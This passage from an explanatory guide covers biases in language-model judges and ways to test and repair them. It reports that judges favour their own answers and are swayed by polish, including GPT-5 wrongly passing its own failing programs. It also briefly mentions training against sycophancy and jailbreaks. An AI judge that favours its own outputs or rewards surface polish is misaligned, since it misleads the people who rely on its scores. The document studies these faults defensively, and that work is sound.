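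Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges' leniency towards their own medical answers and computer programs grew with output length, perhaps because longer outputs are harder to check. This pattern fits the second explanation.

The tester can measure the effect of layout by scoring a polished essay as the chatbot wrote it and again as plain paragraphs. If polishing raises the score by 0.6 points with the chatbot's bullet points and by 0.2 without them, layout accounts for 0.4 points of the rise.

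### Predictable wording

A language model gives each word, or piece of a word, a probability based on the text before it. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to the model. If the text has n pieces with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n].

Predictable text has a low perplexity. If a model assigns three pieces of text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely options each time.

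*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared perplexity with the scores models gave when asked to judge eight collections of human-rated texts. For criteria such as fluency, perplexity correlated 0.51 with the human ratings, while the models' scores correlated 0.44. Detailed rubrics added little. GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated 0.468 with human ratings when the instructions only named the criterion and 0.469 when they included a full rubric.

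Those models are now old, but the result shows how a judge could agree with people by favouring predictable text, without using its rubric. It doesn't show that any judge did this, because the researchers never varied a text's perplexity to see whether its score changed.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. When judges compared answers in different languages, the correlation between their preferences and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so that difference accounts for 9 to 16% of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, a judge was more likely to choose an English answer if the alternative was in Chinese than if it was also in English.

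Perplexity depends on the model, so comparing two judges gives a stronger test. The tester looks for pairs of paraphrases in which version A is more predictable to one judge and version B is more predictable to the other. If each judge gives the higher score to the version that is more predictable to it, a difference in quality can't explain both preferences. The test requires the models' token probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models.

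### Self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked self-preference to self-recognition. They gave models further training that changed how well they could identify their own text, and the models that were better at this also favoured their own text more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed a simpler explanation, that judges favour familiar text, including their own, which has low perplexity for them.

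A judge that usually picks its own text may just be a good writer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that win rates mix up the two. Having two models judge both sets of texts separates them, as in this invented example:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by A | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Essays by B | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Judge A scores its own essays 0.4 points above judge B's, while judge B scores A's essays only 0.1 points above its own. The 0.3-point difference is the sum of the two models' self-preference, because differences in essay quality and judge strictness cancel out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a crossed design in which judges never score their own answers to look for favouritism between models from the same company.

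Pombal and colleagues had twelve models judge whether computer programs passed particular tests, which can be checked by running the programs. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed a program, and divided the rate for its own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models. GPT-5's ratio was 20, partly because its mistakes are subtler than those of weaker models. On 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own program about five times as often as Claude's.

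Even a ratio of five doesn't necessarily show favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program will probably misunderstand it again when judging the program. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four well-known studies with a control group of matched outputs, and found that the judges' uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant. So the real bias is probably much smaller than the early studies suggested, though not zero.

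Familiarity doesn't seem to explain the remaining bias. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, judges still wrongly passed their own programs 1.48 times as often when the comparison included only the most predictable quarter of programs. The bias was more closely linked to recognition, with a ratio of 1.88 for programs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. But the programs that a model recognises may also be longer or harder to check, so this comparison doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias.

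Changing only the label on a text is a cleaner test. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own work an average of 5.16 when it was truthfully labeled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labeled as someone else's. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and familiarity can't explain it because the judges saw the same work both times.

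Hiding which model wrote an answer may still do little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight judges of medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. The judges favoured answers by related models by about the same amount, so switching to another model from the same company wouldn't solve the problem. Seven of the eight judges remained biased without a rubric. This shows only that the rubric wasn't the cause, which is not enough to support the paper's inference that better rubrics won't help much.

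Poor judgment can also look like self-preference. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 drew a chart crammed with information where a human designer drew a simple one. A model that can't see why its chart is cluttered would choose it over the designer's even if it didn't recognise the chart as its own.

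### Model-like prose in creative writing

Judges may also favor the kind of prose that language models write, whichever model wrote it. Creative writing is a good place to look for this, because predictable wording is less of a virtue in a story than in a summary. The 2024 perplexity study has some evidence of this difference. On news summaries, perplexity had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings, slightly better than the 0.38 for judges with a full rubric. On two collections of stories, the correlations for perplexity were only 0.24 and 0.28, compared with 0.32 and 0.34 for the judges.

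*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five sets of human preferences about writing into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments. Most of the language models tested, including leading reasoning models of the time, did barely better than chance. The researchers also trained models to assess writing, using professional writers' edits of AI text, and these reached 74% accuracy. When one of these models chose among several revisions of a draft, experienced writers preferred its choice 66% of the time. So training on professional edits can improve a judge's assessment of prose beyond what general training provides.

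Accuracy near 50% doesn't reveal whether a judge is guessing or has a consistent taste that is wrong half the time. Consider two versions of a sentence in a short story:

- My father kept every receipt in a biscuit tin.
- In a battered biscuit tin, my father kept the quiet record of a careful life.

The second version explains what the receipts mean, while the first leaves that to the reader. A judge that always chose sentences like the second would be right only when experts preferred the more ornate version. Calculating its accuracy separately for pairs where experts did and didn't prefer the ornate version would reveal this preference.

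To distinguish a shared taste from self-preference, the tester can have three models rewrite paragraphs that experienced writers consider good, and then have all three score the originals and the rewrites. If each judge gives higher scores only to its own rewrites, the problem is self-preference, and a different judge would help. If every judge gives higher scores to every rewrite, and the writers think the rewrites are no better, then the models share a taste, and switching between them won't fix the problem.

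### Inside models that score essays

*Inside the Scorer* looked for the source of surface effects in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading an essay. The study used 75 responses from an English test for college students in Taiwan and 25 small open-weight base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. On the longest writing task, a simple formula applied to the activations could explain an average of 77% of the variation in human marks.

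To find out how the models used this information, the researchers had another language model damage good responses in one respect at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. The average difference in activations between the originals and the damaged copies gave a direction for each quality. They then added a direction to the activations while the model scored a damaged response:

new activations = old activations + α × m × d,

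where d is the direction, m is the typical size of the activations and α sets the strength.

On average, the direction matching the damaged trait raised a response's score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched direction did, less than 2% of the total effect. If a model assessed grammar and vocabulary separately, the grammar direction should repair the score of a response with damaged grammar better than the vocabulary direction does. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest general influence on scores, while the direction for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect.

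These models seem to rely on a single shared measure of quality, which surface features can easily shift. If larger judges work the same way, polishing a paper could raise its score for soundness even though its experiments haven't changed. Human markers can have a similar fault, called the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every separate score.

The study can't establish that current judges work this way, because the largest model had about 10 billion parameters and the median correlation between the models' scores and human marks was only 0.41. The seven models that agreed best with people showed the same pattern, but even their agreement was mediocre. The result does suggest a problem with repairing a judge by changing its internals, since reducing its response to spelling might also reduce its response to everything else.

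### Requiring quoted evidence

A less invasive repair is to make the judge support its score with quotations. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RULERS that does this. A model first turns the rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every text. The judge scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and cites evidence from the text, and a program checks the citation. Finally, the system adjusts the scores to the human scale using 200 texts with human marks.

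With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement with human marks on student essays rose considerably:

| Method | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Ask for a score | 0.458 |
| Ask for a score, then adjust it to the human scale | 0.541 |
| RULERS without quoted evidence | 0.683 |
| Full RULERS | 0.708 |

Most of the gain came from parts of the system other than the quotations. Removing the quotations lowered agreement with human marks on all four of the study's datasets, but by at most 0.05, and none of the drops was much larger than its standard error. Agreement stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded or reordered the rubric. They did not edit the essays, so the study doesn't show whether RULERS reduces the effect of polish. The final adjustment could even restore that effect if the human markers rewarded polish.

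Checking that a quotation is genuine doesn't show that it supports the score. The polished version of the high-street paragraph contains the sentence "A trial on six weekends last summer showed that the policy increases shops' takings." A judge could accurately quote this sentence as strong evidence, although it claims more than the trial showed. It is also difficult to show that evidence is missing by quoting the text.

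A checklist can also make a judge less sensitive to real flaws. Suppose ten items, each worth up to 2 points, determine a score from 1 to 6. If a flaw lowers one item from 2 to 1, the score falls by 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 points, and rounding to a whole number will often hide the drop. Rounding would also hide many surface effects, so the judge might look more robust only because it reacts less to everything. And if a developer adds an item for every trick that has fooled the judge, such as repeating paragraphs, the checklist may catch only those tricks.

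### Averaging over reworded instructions

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tests a different correction, which is to give judges five wordings of the same instructions and combine the scores. Across five runs with identical instructions, the judges' chance-corrected agreement was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it fell to 0.24 by the paper's headline figure, or about 0.40 on average in its results by task. People who worked from the same reworded instructions had an agreement of 0.80.

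Combining the scores improved their correlation with human ratings on all three datasets with public ratings:

| Dataset | Original instructions | Average of five wordings | Majority score only | Majority score, or average if none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues favour the majority score, but that method gives no score unless more than half of the wordings agree. On tasks with more than two possible scores, that happened in only 59% of cases. The correlations in that column therefore leave out the hardest texts. A school has to mark every essay, and for that the simple average did better than the last method on two of the three datasets.

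Some of the improvement may come from judging each text five times rather than from the different wordings. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with five repeats of one wording. A fair comparison would need a higher temperature than they used, because at a temperature near 0 the repeats would be almost identical.

To save money, they trained a small model to predict when a single judgment would be enough, and report that this cuts the average from five judgments per text to about two. They calculated that average as if a single judgment were enough for every text, but on tasks with more than two possible scores, it was enough for only 44% of texts. With the other texts included, the average is about three at the small model's reported accuracy.

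Averaging also can't remove a bias that every wording shares. Combining judges from different companies can reduce self-preference, because they don't all favour the same writer. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five models cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4. On simpler tasks, which checked whether a text followed instructions such as "no commas", the vote produced no significant reduction. The judges also shared some errors, which voting can't correct.

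Majority voting can make a judge miss subtle flaws. If each of the five wordings has a 40% chance of detecting a planted flaw, independently of the others, at least three will detect it only 32% of the time. With a 20% chance each, the majority will detect it 6% of the time. An average would keep some of the penalty in both cases. If the five wordings are chosen because they cancel out one particular edit's effect, they might not cancel out the effect of any other edit.

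### Removing layout before judging

If layout is the cause, a program can remove it before the text goes to the judge. Let N(x) be the text x without its bold type, bullet points and extra spaces. If an edit T changes only those features, then N(T(x)) = N(x), so the judge receives the same text both times and any remaining difference in score is noise.

Of these repairs, only this one guarantees invariance, and it does so only for the features the program removes. How much it improves scores depends on how large the layout effect was. On RAND's ten student essays, for example, layout changes did no more harm than grading identical copies, so there was no clear fault to repair.

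Removing layout also removes any information it carried. A judge scoring organisation could not penalise an essay for having no paragraphs if the program had removed the paragraph breaks from every essay. The tester can keep the original layout for scoring organisation and use plain text for the other criteria.

Turning bullet points into paragraphs can leave other chatbot habits in place, such as a series of short, parallel sentences, and the judge may favour those too. A test that only adds and removes bullet points would not detect that preference.

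### Training for consistent answers

Developers who can change the model can train it to respond the same way to equivalent inputs. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this for requests containing irrelevant cues, such as a user's mention of a preferred answer. One method trains the model to give the same answer with the cue as it gave without it. The other trains the model's activations to match instead of its answers. The two methods reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash about equally, but matching answers worked better against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety rules.

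The method could be adapted to train essay judges, although the researchers were not using it for that. The judge would score an original essay, then learn to give its paraphrase the same score. This would make the judge more consistent but not more accurate, because if it gave a weak essay a 5, it would learn to give the paraphrase a 5 too.

The choice of training target matters. Suppose training tries to make

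[f(T(x)) − f(x)]²

as small as possible and can change both scores. A judge that gives every essay a 4 reduces this to 0. Fixing f(x) at the score the judge gave before training avoids that solution, but faulty paraphrases can still make the judge less sensitive. If some of them change "most of the shops" to "the shops", the judge will learn to ignore exaggeration. Including essays with planted flaws, with lower target scores, would help prevent this.

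The judge may also learn to recognise the training edits. After seeing thousands of paraphrases by one model, it could ignore that model's style but still reward another model's.

### Retesting the repaired judge

A repaired judge should be tested on new surface edits and new planted flaws, in essays that were not used in the repair. The invented results below show changes in score for a judge before repair and after each of three different repairs.

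| Edit | Before | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish of the kind used in the repair | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| New kind of polish | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| New planted flaw | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

All three repairs look equally good on the familiar edits. Repair A has mostly fitted those edits, and repair B has made the judge insensitive. Only repair C reduces the effect of new polish while keeping most of the penalty for a flaw.

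The retest needs different kinds of edits from the repair, because new paraphrases by the same model with the same instructions are too similar to the old ones. A tester who used one model's paraphrases during the repair could use paraphrases by humans and by another company's model for the retest. The retest should also include new kinds of planted flaws. Otherwise, a judge that has learned to look for missing evidence may pass while overlooking contradictions. Some essays should be both flawed and polished, as in the crossed design.

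The tester also has to measure the noise floor again, since a repair can make a judge's scores more or less erratic. If averaging has reduced the noise, the retest may detect a small effect of polish that the first test missed, which doesn't mean the repair caused it. Comparing the average shifts before and after the repair, with confidence intervals, avoids that mistake.

If the judge fails the retest and its developer adjusts it in response, the edits used in that retest have influenced the repair, so the next retest needs a new set. It is worth preparing several sets at the start and keeping at least one hidden from everyone who works on the judge.
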